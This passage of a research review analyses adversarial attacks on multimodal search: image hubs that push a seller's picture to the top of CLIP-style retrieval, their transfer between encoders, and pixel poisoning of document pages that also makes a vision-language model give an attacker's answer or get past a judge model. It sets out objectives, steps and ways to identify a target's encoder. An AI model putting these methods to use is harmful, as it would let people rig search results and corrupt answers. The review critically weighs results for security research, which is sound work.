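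The proxies probably work because all captions are short English descriptions of something a person could see or hear, and a text model gives them vectors in one part of the space whatever they describe. An image moved into that part of the space has an advantage over every ordinary photograph, since those start out nearly at right angles to the texts. Shoppers tend to type fragments such as "black running shoes 42" and rarely write full sentences. How well the attack works on a real shop would depend on how far the centre of such fragments lies from the centre of public captions, which the MS COCO tests don't measure.

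Concept-specific hubs seemed to survive the change of source much better:

| Source of the attacker's queries | Universal R@1 | Word-based R@1 | Cluster-based R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| AudioCaps | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

The cluster-based column assumes an attacker with some information about the real queries, which are the MS COCO captions. To form the clusters, the researchers pooled these captions with the proxy captions and divided the whole set into 300 groups. For each group that contained both kinds, they computed the hub from the proxy captions alone and tested it on the MS COCO captions in the same group. The real queries therefore helped determine which captions were grouped together, and an attacker without them couldn't have formed the same groups.

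The choice of test captions causes a bigger problem. A real caption counts only if it falls into the same group as some of the proxies, so its vector is already near theirs. A caption on the same subject whose vector falls into another group doesn't count against the hub. The 96.7% for AudioCaps therefore shows that a hub fitted to proxy queries captures real queries close to those proxies. It doesn't show what share of searches on a chosen subject a seller would reach, and it gives no information about groups without proxies.

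The standard deviation for the cluster-based hubs is 0.0 points on the bird descriptions, compared with 8.7 on AudioCaps and 17.7 on MSR-VTT. The simplest explanation is that very few groups, perhaps only one, contained both bird descriptions and MS COCO captions and could be tested. A fairer test would cluster the proxy captions without using the real ones, then choose the test captions by an independent label, such as the object in the photograph.

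The word-based test comes closer to this. For each word that occurs in both sources, the attacker computes the centroid of the proxy captions containing it, and the researchers test the hub on the MS COCO captions containing it. The researchers used the real captions to find the shared words, but a seller could easily guess search words like "dog" or "shoes" without a search log. With MSR-VTT captions as the proxy, the word-based hub came first for an average of 67.1% of the test captions, nearly twice the universal hub's share. With bird descriptions as the proxy, it came first for 18.2%, about four times the universal hub's share.

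Results varied widely between words around these averages, with standard deviations of 20 to 31 points, so some hubs captured nearly every caption containing their word and others captured few. A seller couldn't tell in advance which kind of word he had. The proxy tests also gave better results than the earlier word-based test, which reached only 28.6% even though the attacker had the real captions. Having less information can't have helped the attacker, so the words must have been easier or the tests must have differed in some other way. The 67.1% is best compared with the universal hub's 35.8% from the same source.

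Further evidence about proxy queries comes from Li and colleagues' work on text search. They gathered questions from public datasets, embedded them with the victim's model, clustered the embeddings and inserted vectors near the cluster centres. On 10 of 14 datasets, the inserted vectors took more than 30% of the top-ten places, and on one dataset they took 98.3%. On six datasets, this worked better than computing the centres from the database's own stored vectors. Questions resemble one another in form even when their topics differ, so an attacker can use questions from one source to estimate where those from another will be embedded.

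This attacker had two advantages over a seller with one photograph. He inserted many vectors (1% of the database in the main tests), and he could write them directly into the database. A seller has to move the photograph's vector to the same position by changing pixels within a set limit.

On the four datasets where the attack did poorly, the queries and the stored texts had high average cosines, from 0.594 to 0.949. Zhang and colleagues had similar difficulty with bird photographs. Queries that lie among the stored items already have neighbours closer to them than the centre is. These results suggest that an attacker with only proxy queries has the best chance where people search with one kind of input for another, as in text-to-image search, provided the attacker can compute the vectors with the victim's own model.

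## 2024–2026: whether promotion survives a change of embedding model

A seller who doesn't have the shop's embedding model has to compute a hub on public models and hope that it transfers. In the digit experiments of 2020, a perturbation transferred between small networks kept about half its effect on average, but those networks were all trained on the same images. Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial hubs transfer between the four public models in their main experiment, and then whether they transfer to a demonstration search engine. They also tried an attack that needs only the victim model's outputs.

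### Fitting one image to several models

Each embedding model has a vector space of its own. The centre of the captions in one model gives no clue to where that centre lies in another, and the vectors may not even have the same number of coordinates. The attacker therefore needs a separate target for each surrogate:

1. Collect a sample of queries, for example 100 captions.
2. Compute the captions' vectors with each surrogate's text network and average them. This gives one centroid cₖ for each of the K surrogates.
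3. Pass the image through all K image networks and measure its cosine with the centroid in each space.
4. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the average of the K cosines, clip the image back into the budget, and repeat from step 3.

In symbols, the attacker tries to

maximise (1/K) Σₖ cos(fₖ(x + δ), cₖ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Bai and colleagues had proposed the same kind of averaging for pictures of pedestrians, using a single probe instead of the centroid. The attacker has to fit one perturbation, within one budget, to all K surrogates, so the image will usually end up farther from each model's centre than if it had been fitted to that model alone.

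Zhang and colleagues attacked each of their four models in turn, using the other three as surrogates. The gallery and queries were again the 5,000 MS COCO photographs and their 25,000 captions. The table compares the hub's R@1 with the result of a direct attack. An unaltered image would come first for about 0.02% of captions by chance.

| Victim model | Hub R@1, victim's own weights | Hub R@1, other three models as surrogates |
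|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 0.1% |

The hub kept 90% of its first places on two of the models and lost nearly all of them on the other two. How easily a model could be attacked directly did not predict how well the attack transferred to it, since OpenCLIP-RN50 was the easiest of the four to attack directly and the hardest to attack by transfer.

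### Two models with one image encoder

The two high figures arose because the victim model and one of the surrogates shared a visual encoder, the network that turns images into vectors. As Zhang and colleagues point out, ImageBind extends OpenCLIP-ViT to more types of data but keeps its visual encoder. Whenever one of these models was the victim, the other was among the surrogates.

How close this comes to a direct attack depends on the checkpoint, or set of trained weights. OpenCLIP offers many, and Zhang and colleagues don't name the ones they used. Their results on unaltered galleries suggest that ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT were practically the same model. On the captions, ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT had an R@1 of 48.4% and 48.5%, an R@5 of 72.7% and 72.8%, and an R@10 of 81.0% and 81.1%. On the bird photographs, R@1 was 59.2% and 59.5%. Two models with separately trained weights would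 be unlikely to agree this closely on every measure.

If the encoders were the same, the attacker in these two tests had the victim's image network. The tests would then belong with the same-model cases, and the drop from about 85% to 77% would mostly come from fitting the image to two further models at once. An attack on ImageBind with OpenCLIP-ViT as the only surrogate would help check this. Zhang and colleagues left out their single-surrogate results because ensembles worked better, but that may be true on average and not for this pair.

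The figures for concept-specific hubs have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues computed these hubs on ImageBind and tested them on OpenCLIP, word-based hubs came first for 26.1% of the captions on their subject, and cluster-based hubs for 100%. A direct attack on ImageBind had given 28.6% and 100%. Such a small drop is to be expected if the OpenCLIP model was the ViT version. Zhang and colleagues report much weaker transfer between other pairs of models.

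### Why a partial shift wins so few searches

The hub did have an effect on AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50, where its median ranks were 597 and 764, against 2,500 by chance. For a typical caption, it ranked above about 85% of the gallery or more. Zhou and colleagues had judged their digit attacks by the gain in rank. By that measure, the hub kept 69% to 76% of the gain from a direct attack, which is better than most of the digit results, although this compares medians with means. But the hub came first for only about 25 to 50 of the 25,000 captions. Chance would give 5, and the strongest natural hub on ImageBind came first for 102.

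Rank and R@1 diverge because a search result depends on many comparisons at once. An attacker who wants a classifier to get a picture wrong can usually accept any wrong label, and succeeds as soon as the picture crosses the nearest boundary. An inserted image has to score higher than the gallery's genuine matches, and it has to do so again for every query. Let the threshold tₖ(q) be the score of the k-th best existing image for query q. Then, ignoring ties,

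R@k of the inserted image = share of queries with cos(f(x + δ), q) > tₖ(q).

A perturbation that raises the cosine and still leaves it below tₖ(q) adds nothing to R@k.

The averages from ImageBind give an estimate of how far an image has to move. An image at an angle φ from the centre of the captions has an average cosine of 0.454 cos φ with them. An ordinary photograph starts about 88° from the centre, and the direct attack brings it to about 30°. The table shows the results of moving an image only part of that distance.

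| Share of the direct attack's movement | Angle from the centre | Average cosine with the captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88° | 0.01 |
| 25% | 74° | 0.13 |
| 50% | 59° | 0.23 |
| 75% | 45° | 0.32 |
| 100% | 30° | 0.39 |

A caption's average cosine with its own photograph is 0.311. An image that has moved halfway scores 0.23, far above the typical unrelated photograph, so it would rank above most of the gallery but below the pictures that show something like what the caption describes. It scores as high as the correct photographs only after about three-quarters of the movement.

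AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP-RN50 have their own embedding spaces, so the numbers there will differ, but the pattern of ranks is what we would expect from this calculation. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation in words, saying that the transferred perturbation pushes the image towards the centre of the queries in the victim's space, but not far enough to make it the nearest neighbour of many of them.

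### The Pinecone demo

The closest thing to a field test was an attack on Pinecone's image-to-image search application, which was part of a tutorial for developers and had no shoppers. Users can add pictures to the application, and according to Pinecone's *Image search* (2023), the guide published with the code, a new picture can appear in results immediately because the system doesn't have to rebuild its index.

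Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows that the application uses CLIP but not which version. They computed the hub on OpenCLIP-ViT alone and tested it with the gallery and queries from the earlier bird experiment. The table compares the result with two of the direct attacks from that experiment. The last column shows how often the system ranked the right species first without an attack.

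| Attack | Hub R@1 | Hub R@3 | Hub R@5 | System's R@1 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred to Pinecone's application | 7.5% | 21.4% | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| Direct, OpenCLIP-ViT | 4.1% | 34.6% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
| Direct, OpenCLIP-RN50 | 20.0% | 45.7% | 59.4% | 22.0% |
| Chance | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | |

Zhang and colleagues call the transferred result comparable to their simulated ones, which is generous. The transferred hub ranked first more often than the hub in the direct attack on OpenCLIP-ViT, but Pinecone's application was much worse at recognising birds, which makes it easier for a hub to rank first. OpenCLIP-RN50 is the fairer comparison because it recognised birds about as poorly as the application did. The transferred hub ranked first a bit over a third as often as the hub did on that model, and ranked in the top five about half as often.

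Zhang and colleagues describe the application's version of CLIP as unspecified, but the code in Pinecone's tutorial loads clip-vit-base-patch32, a model that anyone can download and that produces vectors of 512 numbers. The copy of the code in the repository that the hub paper cites loads the same model and was last changed in July 2024, five months before the paper appeared. Unless the researchers swapped the model themselves, an attacker who read the code could have mounted a direct attack.

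This makes the test more useful as evidence about transfer, because we now know roughly how the two models differed. The surrogate and the victim were both CLIP models with a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into square patches. They can't have been the same checkpoint, since one recognised more than twice as many birds as the other. The test is therefore the best available measurement of hub transfer between two models of the same family with different weights. Promotion clearly survived, at roughly half strength in the top five.

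The set-up favoured the attack in other ways. The gallery was again very small, with only 200 pictures. Zhang and colleagues also start each hub from a random gallery image, so the inserted image already showed a bird. An advertisement for a lamp would start farther from the bird photographs in the vector space. Every query was also a photograph of a bird, so the hub needed to be near only one part of that space, whereas a general shop receives queries for many kinds of product.

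### Calling the victim's model 100,000 times

An attacker who can't guess which model the victim uses may still be able to run images through it. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a random-search method originally designed to attack classifiers. The attacker makes a small random change to the picture, has the victim's model embed the result, and keeps the change if it brings the picture closer to the queries. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients but does need many attempts, and Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 per image.

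The trial-and-error attack had some effect on all four models. It worked best on OpenCLIP-RN50, where the hub appeared in the first ten results for 23.4% of captions and had a median rank of about 42. A direct attack on the same model put a hub in the first ten for 99.7% of captions. But on the two models where transfer failed, the transferred hub's best median rank was 597, so trial and error worked much better than transfer for an unfamiliar encoder.

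The method requires a model that will return the embedding of any picture the attacker sends, but a shop's search page shows only products, not vectors. Such access is more plausible if the shop rents its embedding model from a company that sells the same service to everyone. The attacker can then do all the work through their own account, and the shop sees only the finished picture. At one call per second, 100,000 calls take about 28 hours. The recommender attack by Cohen and colleagues needed only 640 trials, but each was a new product photograph uploaded to the shop itself, where somebody could notice.

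Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but haven't tested this. An attacker would first compute a hub on public models, then refine it by random search with calls to the victim. A transferred hub already ranks in about the top 15% for a typical caption, so the search would start much closer to its goal than it would from an ordinary photograph.

### Disruption within and across families

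Most research on transfer between models like CLIP studies disruption, in which the attacker tries to stop an image from matching its correct text. The results show which models are similar enough for an attack on one to work on another, but they provide much less evidence about how often a promoted image would reach the first page of search results.

In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) looked for a single perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, that spoils the matching of any image it is added to. Their attack, HRA, pushes each image's vector away from its original position and from its caption. It also replaces one word in the text. They computed the perturbation on one model and tested it on others, using Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs.

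The paper's main figures are a poor guide for image search because the attack also replaces a word in the text, and a seller can't edit what shoppers type. In text-to-image search, the full attack computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 succeeded on ALBEF, a model from another family, in 70.3% of cases. The new word alone succeeded in about 58% and the altered image alone in 21.2%. The next table gives results for the altered image alone, again computed on CLIP ViT-B/16. In the names of the vision transformers, B and L mean base and large, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

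| Victim model | Its image network | Disruption success, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (the surrogate itself) | Vision transformer | 89.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Convolutional network | 76.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Convolutional network | 74.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Vision transformer | 66.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Vision transformer | 45.7% |
| TCL | Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 24.4% |
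| ALBEF | Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 21.2% |

Transfer was two to four times as strong within the CLIP family as outside it. The design of the image network doesn't explain this. ALBEF and TCL use the same ViT-B/16 design as the surrogate and were the least affected, while the two CLIP models with convolutional networks, a quite different design, were the most affected after the surrogate itself. The researchers conclude that models trained with similar objectives share more weaknesses. CLIP learns only to bring matching pictures and captions together, whereas ALBEF and TCL add a network that combines the two and have additional training objectives.

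That conclusion fits the table, but other factors may have affected the results. ALBEF and TCL take larger images than CLIP, so the researchers had to enlarge the perturbation from 224 to 384 pixels a side, which may have weakened it. The CLIP models may also have learned from the same images, and the test can't separate the effect of shared training images from that of the training objective.

The HRA result is also hard to reconcile with the hub experiment. Zhang and colleagues attribute successful transfer to similar architecture, based on two models that share an encoder and two that don't. Yet the hub came first for only 0.1% of captions on OpenCLIP-RN50, a CLIP model, even though the surrogates included another CLIP model. HRA disrupted 76.4% of searches on a CLIP model with the same kind of image network. The checkpoints, budgets and methods differ, but most of the gap probably comes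 from measuring success differently, since one figure counts disrupted searches and the other counts captions for which the hub ranked first.

To disrupt a search, the attacker has to push the right photograph out of first place. Even without an attack, ImageBind ranks the right MS COCO photograph first for only 48.4% of captions, so the runner-up is often close behind and a small push is enough. A promoted image starts far from the query and has to outrank every other image. The distance to the threshold matters more than whether the attack raises or lowers an image. In the digit experiments, which measured average rank and so had no threshold, raising a candidate transferred better than lowering one.

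The choice of surrogate also matters, because transfer is not symmetrical. ETU, an older attack in the same comparison that alters only images, disrupted 61.3% of searches when the researchers computed it on CLIP ViT-B/16 and tested it on CLIP ResNet-50, but 17.5% when they swapped the two models. They suggest that some models pick up the features that others rely on, but not vice versa. An attacker who can use only one surrogate would therefore benefit from testing several before choosing, and a result in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

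### Room for better transfer

The hub experiment may understate how well a more determined attacker's images would transfer to another embedding model. Zhang and colleagues averaged over surrogate models but otherwise used plain PGD. Research on disruption has found that the optimisation method can greatly change how well an attack transfers while barely changing its success against the model it was optimised on.

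HRA corrects each step using the previous gradient and an estimate of the next few, to keep the perturbation from fitting only the surrogate. When Zhang, Bai and Huang removed this correction from the full attack, success on the surrogate stayed at about 95%, but success fell from 85.7% to 60.8% on CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 70.3% to 68.5% on ALBEF. The correction helped far more inside the CLIP family than outside it, although the replaced word accounted for most of the success on ALBEF and may hide part of the correction's effect there.

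*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also studies disruption, gives a reason to distrust good results on the surrogate. In preliminary experiments, more elaborate losses, including the triplet loss from which CA+ takes its penalty, mainly improved the attack on the surrogate and gave little or no benefit on other models. Existing attacks typically alter the text, then the image, then the text again. Ren and colleagues dropped the last stage because it fitted the attack too closely to the surrogate. This change, together with better selection of the words to attack, raised transfer on Flickr30K by 8 to 15 percentage points over the best earlier method, in about a third of the time.

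They argue that a perturbation transfers better from a flat part of the loss, where small changes to the picture hardly affect the result, than from a deeper but sharper minimum. A hub optimized for 1,000 steps to approach the centre of the queries may have ended up in such a sharp minimum. If so, stopping earlier or searching for flat regions could improve its transfer. But little is needed to count as disruption, so a method that raises the disruption rate from 60% to 75% may still leave a promoted image ranked below the genuine matches. The 0.1% and 0.2% results come from one method and don't show whether a better one exists.

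### Guessing the shop's encoder

Zhang and colleagues see the need for a similar surrogate as a minor obstacle. They argue that a fairly small pool of image and audio encoders dominates real deployments, so attackers can guess which encoder a system uses and include a similar one among their surrogates.

They give no count of deployed encoders, but the claim has some support. *ImageAuditor* made the same assumption about systems that retrieve images for language models. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe CLIP as the typical vision encoder in language models that accept pictures, which is a related use but not search. The one outside application in the hub experiments ran a stock CLIP model.

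Knowing the model family doesn't tell an attacker which weights a service uses, though. Pinecone's documentation includes a tutorial that uses a CLIP ViT-B/32, and another page covers a ViT-B/32 version trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures. An attacker who correctly guessed "CLIP, ViT-B/32" would still have at least two sets of weights to choose from on this one company's site. The bird test suggests that choosing the wrong model within the family loses about half of the top-five places in a tiny gallery, and no one has measured the loss in a large one.

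The attacker may not have to guess which embedding model the victim uses. In the leave-one-out test, a hub fitted to three models kept 90% of its first places when one of the three had the victim's encoder, so an attacker could fit the hub to every popular checkpoint and need only one to match. But all the checkpoints would share the same small perturbation budget, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test how the hub weakens with ten or twenty surrogates. A seller with several listings could instead fit a separate image to each checkpoint and see which one rises in the results.

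The seller could even identify the shop's embedding model before altering any images. The shop's product pictures and search results are public, so the seller could rank the same pictures with each public model and see which ranking is closest to the shop's. In a real shop, sales figures, prices and paid placement would also affect the order and make the comparison less clear, but the model behind a pure similarity search would be easy to identify.

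All of this works only against a model that the attacker can download. A company that trains its own encoder, or adapts a public one to its own products, has weights that are not public. A hub made for the original model may or may not work on an adapted copy, depending on how close the two remain. In the digit experiments, a difference in weights alone removed about half of the gain in rank. The hub results show that an image can keep most of its gain in rank and still lose most of its appearances at the top of the list. The reply by Zhang and colleagues is therefore convincing for sites that use an unmodified public model but unproven for the rest, which may include many of the largest marketplaces.

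Zhang and colleagues changed the embedding model in one set of experiments and the source of the queries in another. In the tests with a different model, the attacker still had a sample of the real queries. When the attacker had the search system's own model but used video captions in place of real queries, the universal hub came first in 35.8% of searches. A seller with neither the shop's model nor its search logs would face both changes at once, and it is unknown how much of that success would remain even on a different checkpoint of the same model family.

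## 2025–2026: promoted page images in document search

Document search ranks the pages of reports, manuals or websites by how well they match a typed question. Most programs first extract the text, which for a scanned page means recognising the letters, working out the layout and cutting the result into passages. Since 2024, some systems have skipped these steps and computed embeddings from a picture of the whole page. The gallery then consists of page images, and anyone who can add a document can also alter its pixels.

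Two groups of researchers have attacked document search systems that use page images. Both tested the model ColPali, and one group had far more success against it than the other.

### One vector per page or a thousand

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding*, introduced DSE, which gives each page a single vector and compares it with the question's vector by cosine similarity. Their gallery held 1,267,874 screenshots of Wikipedia pages. DSE's top-ranked page contained the answer for 46.2% of 3,610 test questions.

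*ColPali* (2024) describes a model that keeps many vectors per page. ColPali divides the page into 1,024 patches and computes a vector of 128 numbers for each. It also computes a vector for each token of the query, a token being a word or part of a word. The score of page d for query q is

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ.

For each query token, the system finds the page patch that matches it best, then adds up the scores of these matches. This is called late interaction because the system compares the parts of the query and the page only after computing all their vectors.

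Suppose a user types "rent 2019" and the gallery has two pages of three patches each. Page A gives the rent in one patch and the year in another. All three patches of page B are loosely related to both words.

| | Matches for "rent" | Matches for "2019" | Sum of best matches | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Page B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

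Late interaction ranks page A first, while averaging over the patches would rank page B first. An adversarial hub is usually more like page B, since it is fairly close to many queries but not an excellent match for any.

Late interaction also improves ordinary search. Across ten document collections, ColPali averaged 81.3 on nDCG@5, which measures how well the first five results are ordered. A version that averaged the patch vectors into one scored 58.8.

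### Three ways to alter a page

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, attacked both DSE and ColPali, using the models' weights. They start from an existing page and use small gradient steps, as in PGD, to raise its similarity to a set of queries. They tried three versions:

- Direct optimisation changes the pixels of the page itself.
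- Noise optimisation learns a separate layer of noise and adds it to the page.
- Mask optimisation shrinks the page, puts a white frame around it and changes only the frame.

None of the three versions has a perturbation budget ε, so a pixel value can move anywhere in its valid range. The attacker limits the damage by changing only a set percentage of the values at each step, or by making the frame narrower. The total share of values changed can exceed that percentage, because the attack runs for 3,000 steps and can pick different pixels each time. At full strength, all three versions leave visible marks. Zhuang and colleagues found the noise version least noticeable, since a reader might blame the blur on a slow connection. The frame is conspicuous but leaves the text intact.

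### Known questions and new ones

For the known-query test, the researchers took ten questions and had ChatGPT write nine similar ones for each, making ten groups of ten. They altered the 100 Wikipedia pages that DSE ranked lowest across all the test questions, at around 1.2 millionth place. In all 3,000 attempts on each retriever, the altered page ranked first for all ten questions in its group.

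Much smaller changes were often enough. In tests with a single starting page, changing 0.5% to 1% of the values per step, or using a frame of about 3%, put the page in the first five results for every question. However, the researchers tested each page on the same ten questions they had fitted it to.

To test the pages on new questions, they fitted each page to about 30,000 training questions and tested it on the other 3,610. They again used the full Wikipedia gallery, where an arbitrary page would appear in the first ten results for about 0.0008% of questions. The table shows how often the altered page appeared in the first ten.

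| Retriever | Version | First | First 5 | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | Direct | 11.8% | 32.4% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| | Noise | 11.4% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| | Mask | 10.8% | 30.9% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| ColPali | Direct | 10.3% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 52.0% |
| | Noise | 2.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| | Mask | 2.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 28.3% |

The hubs that Zhang and colleagues made for photo captions ranked first far more often, but in a gallery of only 5,000 images. These results show that an inserted image can also reach the first page of results in a gallery of over a million, for questions the attacker has never seen. To do this, the attacker needs the model and a large sample of real questions, and must visibly damage the page. No version did well on new questions with the milder settings that had worked for known ones.

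Altering pixels also seems to work better than altering words. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) describes an attack on ColBERT, the text retriever whose scoring ColPali adopted. The attack needed 50 inserted passages to succeed on 20.1% of new questions. An attacker can change a pixel value in small steps along the gradient, but has to change text one whole token at a time.

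### The same page in other collections

Zhuang and colleagues also put a page optimised for the Wikipedia questions into ten other collections, where both the documents and the queries were new. The attacker therefore had only proxy queries, but still had the model used for the search. The next table shows how often the directly optimised page reached the first five results. The chance column is five divided by the number of pages in the collection.

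| Collection | Pages | Chance | DSE | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned industry documents | 500 | 1.0% | 69.2% | 20.2% |
| Infographics | 500 | 1.0% | 52.8% | 36.6% |
| Scientific figures | 500 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| French tables | 210 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Financial reports | 1,600 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Energy | 1,000 | 0.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
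| Government | 1,000 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Healthcare | 1,000 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| French environmental reports | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The attack worked very well on two collections and poorly on most of the others. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the weakest results to how those collections differ from Wikipedia, for example in language. Language can't be the only reason, since the page did fairly well on French tables with ColPali but almost never appeared among English financial reports.

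The paper concludes that ColPali is generally less susceptible than DSE. That holds for the Wikipedia questions, but in six of these ten collections the promoted page appeared more often with ColPali than with DSE.

With 100 inserted pages, at least one reached DSE's top five results for 38% to 54% of queries in the four English collections of 1,000 pages. The low end of that range matches chance, since at least one of the 100 would reach the top five for 38% of queries if all the pages were ranked at random. Unaltered Wikipedia pages would probably do worse than chance because they are off topic, but the study doesn't include them for comparison.

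### A page that must also change the answer

*One Pic is All it Takes* attacks systems that retrieve a page and pass it to a vision language model, which reads the page and writes an answer. The inserted page has to rank high and also make the model give the attacker's answer. PGD therefore minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = 2 L_R + L_G.

The retrieval loss L_R falls as the page gets closer to the targeted queries and farther from all other queries. The answer loss L_G falls as the model becomes more likely to write the attacker's answer to the targeted queries and the correct answer to the rest. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and PGD ran for 250 steps.

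The targeted attack is meant to make the page appear for only one query or a few, while the universal attack is meant to make it appear for every query and make the model refuse to answer. The main gallery was the 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence listed in the table above. The researchers fitted the universal page to 80 of its 100 queries and tested it on the remaining 20.

They attacked three embedding models: CLIP, ColPali and GME, a newer model that gives each page one vector. The table shows how often the page came first and, after the slash, how often it reached the top five. The ranges cover the three answering models, and each figure is an average over five starting pages.

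| Targeted queries | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% / 100% | 40–60% / 80–100% | 60–80% / 100% |
| Two unrelated | 100% / 100% | 50–60% / 70–80% | 40–50% / 60–70% |
| Five similar | 80–88% / 80–92% | 12–20% / 56–72% | 20–24% / 56–68% |
| All (tested on new ones) | 90–98% / 99–100% | 0% / 5–6% | 0% / 13–19% |

The targeted pages never appeared for unrelated queries. When the researchers paraphrased the single targeted query, the attack still ranked the page first for all five starting pages on CLIP and four of the five on GME, but only one on ColPali.

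The universal attack worked only on CLIP, which is a poor choice for document search. Without an attack, CLIP ranked a correct page first for 21% of these queries, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME.

The effect on the answer was much stronger than on the ranking. To measure the effect on the answer separately, the researchers gave the altered page to the answering model whether or not the search had found it. With pages fitted to GME, the universal attack then produced the refusal almost word for word. In the working system, GME never ranked the page first, so the answers did not change. In a defence experiment, the reported refusals with ColPali were near-perfect even when the search had to find the page itself, which is hard to reconcile with a page that never came first.

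### Three defences against the altered answer

The three defences tested in *One Pic is All it Takes* included paraphrasing users' queries, which barely affected the universal attack, and passing five pages to the answering model instead of one, which made the attack fail. An attacker who prepared for five pages recovered about half of the effect on CLIP, but this preparation didn't help on ColPali or GME.

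The third defence uses another vision language model to judge whether the page and the answer suit the question. Two of the three judges rejected nearly everything the attack produced. But when the attacker also optimised against the judge, most pages and answers got past it, and the researchers conclude that judges don't make the system more robust. Pages optimised against one judge did almost no better against the others, however, so a judge that the attacker can't identify may still be useful. It would block the answer but leave the page in the search results.

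### Why the results for ColPali differ

The two universal attacks on ColPali gave clearly different results, with the altered page doing better among 1.27 million pages than among 1,000. This is the opposite of the effect expected from gallery size, since *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction* (2025) found that ColPali's ordinary performance falls as the gallery grows. The table compares the two attacks and includes a second gallery of 1,538 pages from *One Pic is All it Takes*.

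| | Pixel poisoning (direct version) | Joint attack on ranking and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 1,267,874 pages | 1,000 or 1,538 pages |
| Queries used to fit the page | About 30,000 | About 80 or 42 |
| New test queries | 3,610 | About 20 or 10 |
| Largest change to a pixel value | No limit | 8/255 |
| Steps | 3,000 | 250 |
| ColPali, first / first 5 | 10.3% / 20.5% | 0–5% / 5–7% |
| Newer single-vector model, first / first 5 | 11.8% / 32.4% (DSE) | 0% / 9–19% (GME) |

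The perturbation budget is probably the main reason. The joint attack had to achieve two goals with small changes to the image, while the other attack had one goal and no limit on the changes. The researchers chose 8/255 because it was enough to succeed on CLIP, and they don't report larger budgets for ColPali or GME. Their results therefore show that these models resist small perturbations, but not whether they resist larger ones.

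Both studies used the artificial intelligence collection, so their results there can be compared more directly. The page that Zhuang and colleagues had optimized for Wikipedia questions ranked in ColPali's top five for 12% of that collection's queries. The joint attack succeeded for 5% to 6%, even though its attacker had sampled queries from the collection. The two ColPali versions differed slightly and the tests were small, but freedom to change the pixels seems to have mattered more than knowing the right kind of query.

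Zhuang and colleagues attribute ColPali's resistance to the greater complexity of its retrieval mechanism. *One Pic is All it Takes* tested this by changing the scoring rule. With late interaction, the universal page never came first. When the researchers averaged over the patches instead of taking the best match, it came first for 25% of queries, as the example with pages A and B would suggest. Part of that increase may arise because ColPali learned its vectors for late interaction and probably ranks genuine pages less well under another rule.

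Late interaction can't be the whole explanation, because GME has one vector per page and also resisted the universal attack. The researchers offer the layout of the vector space as an explanation. In two-dimensional maps of the vectors, CLIP's queries form a cluster far from the pages, while in ColPali and GME, the queries and pages are mixed together. Zhang and colleagues had given the same explanation for why captions were easier to attack than bird photographs. Such maps distort distances, so they are weak evidence on their own.

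Having many vectors per page may help an attacker who knows the queries. Ten similar questions share many of their words, so a page with 1,024 patches could offer a close match for each token. It couldn't do that for 30,000 questions on every subject. This would explain why attacks on ColPali needed smaller changes to the page than attacks on DSE when the questions were known, but ColPali was harder to attack when they were new. Neither study tested this explanation.

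### Pages made without the victim's model

Zhuang and colleagues tested only attackers who have the model's weights. *One Pic is All it Takes* also tested pages made using other models, and none reached the top five results, even for a single known query. Combining several surrogate models didn't help when the victim's models were not among them. This agrees with the near-zero results for hubs on unfamiliar encoders, since CLIP, ColPali and GME are very different models. The tests don't show whether the attack transfers between two versions of the same model.

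Including the victim's models among the surrogates helped much less than in the hub experiments, where the images kept most of their first places. The universal page came first for only 7% of queries on CLIP, compared with over 90% when the attacker fitted it to CLIP alone. The smaller budget and the inclusion of three answering models in the set probably contributed to the drop. An attacker therefore can't count on keeping most of the effect when using a single image against every popular model.

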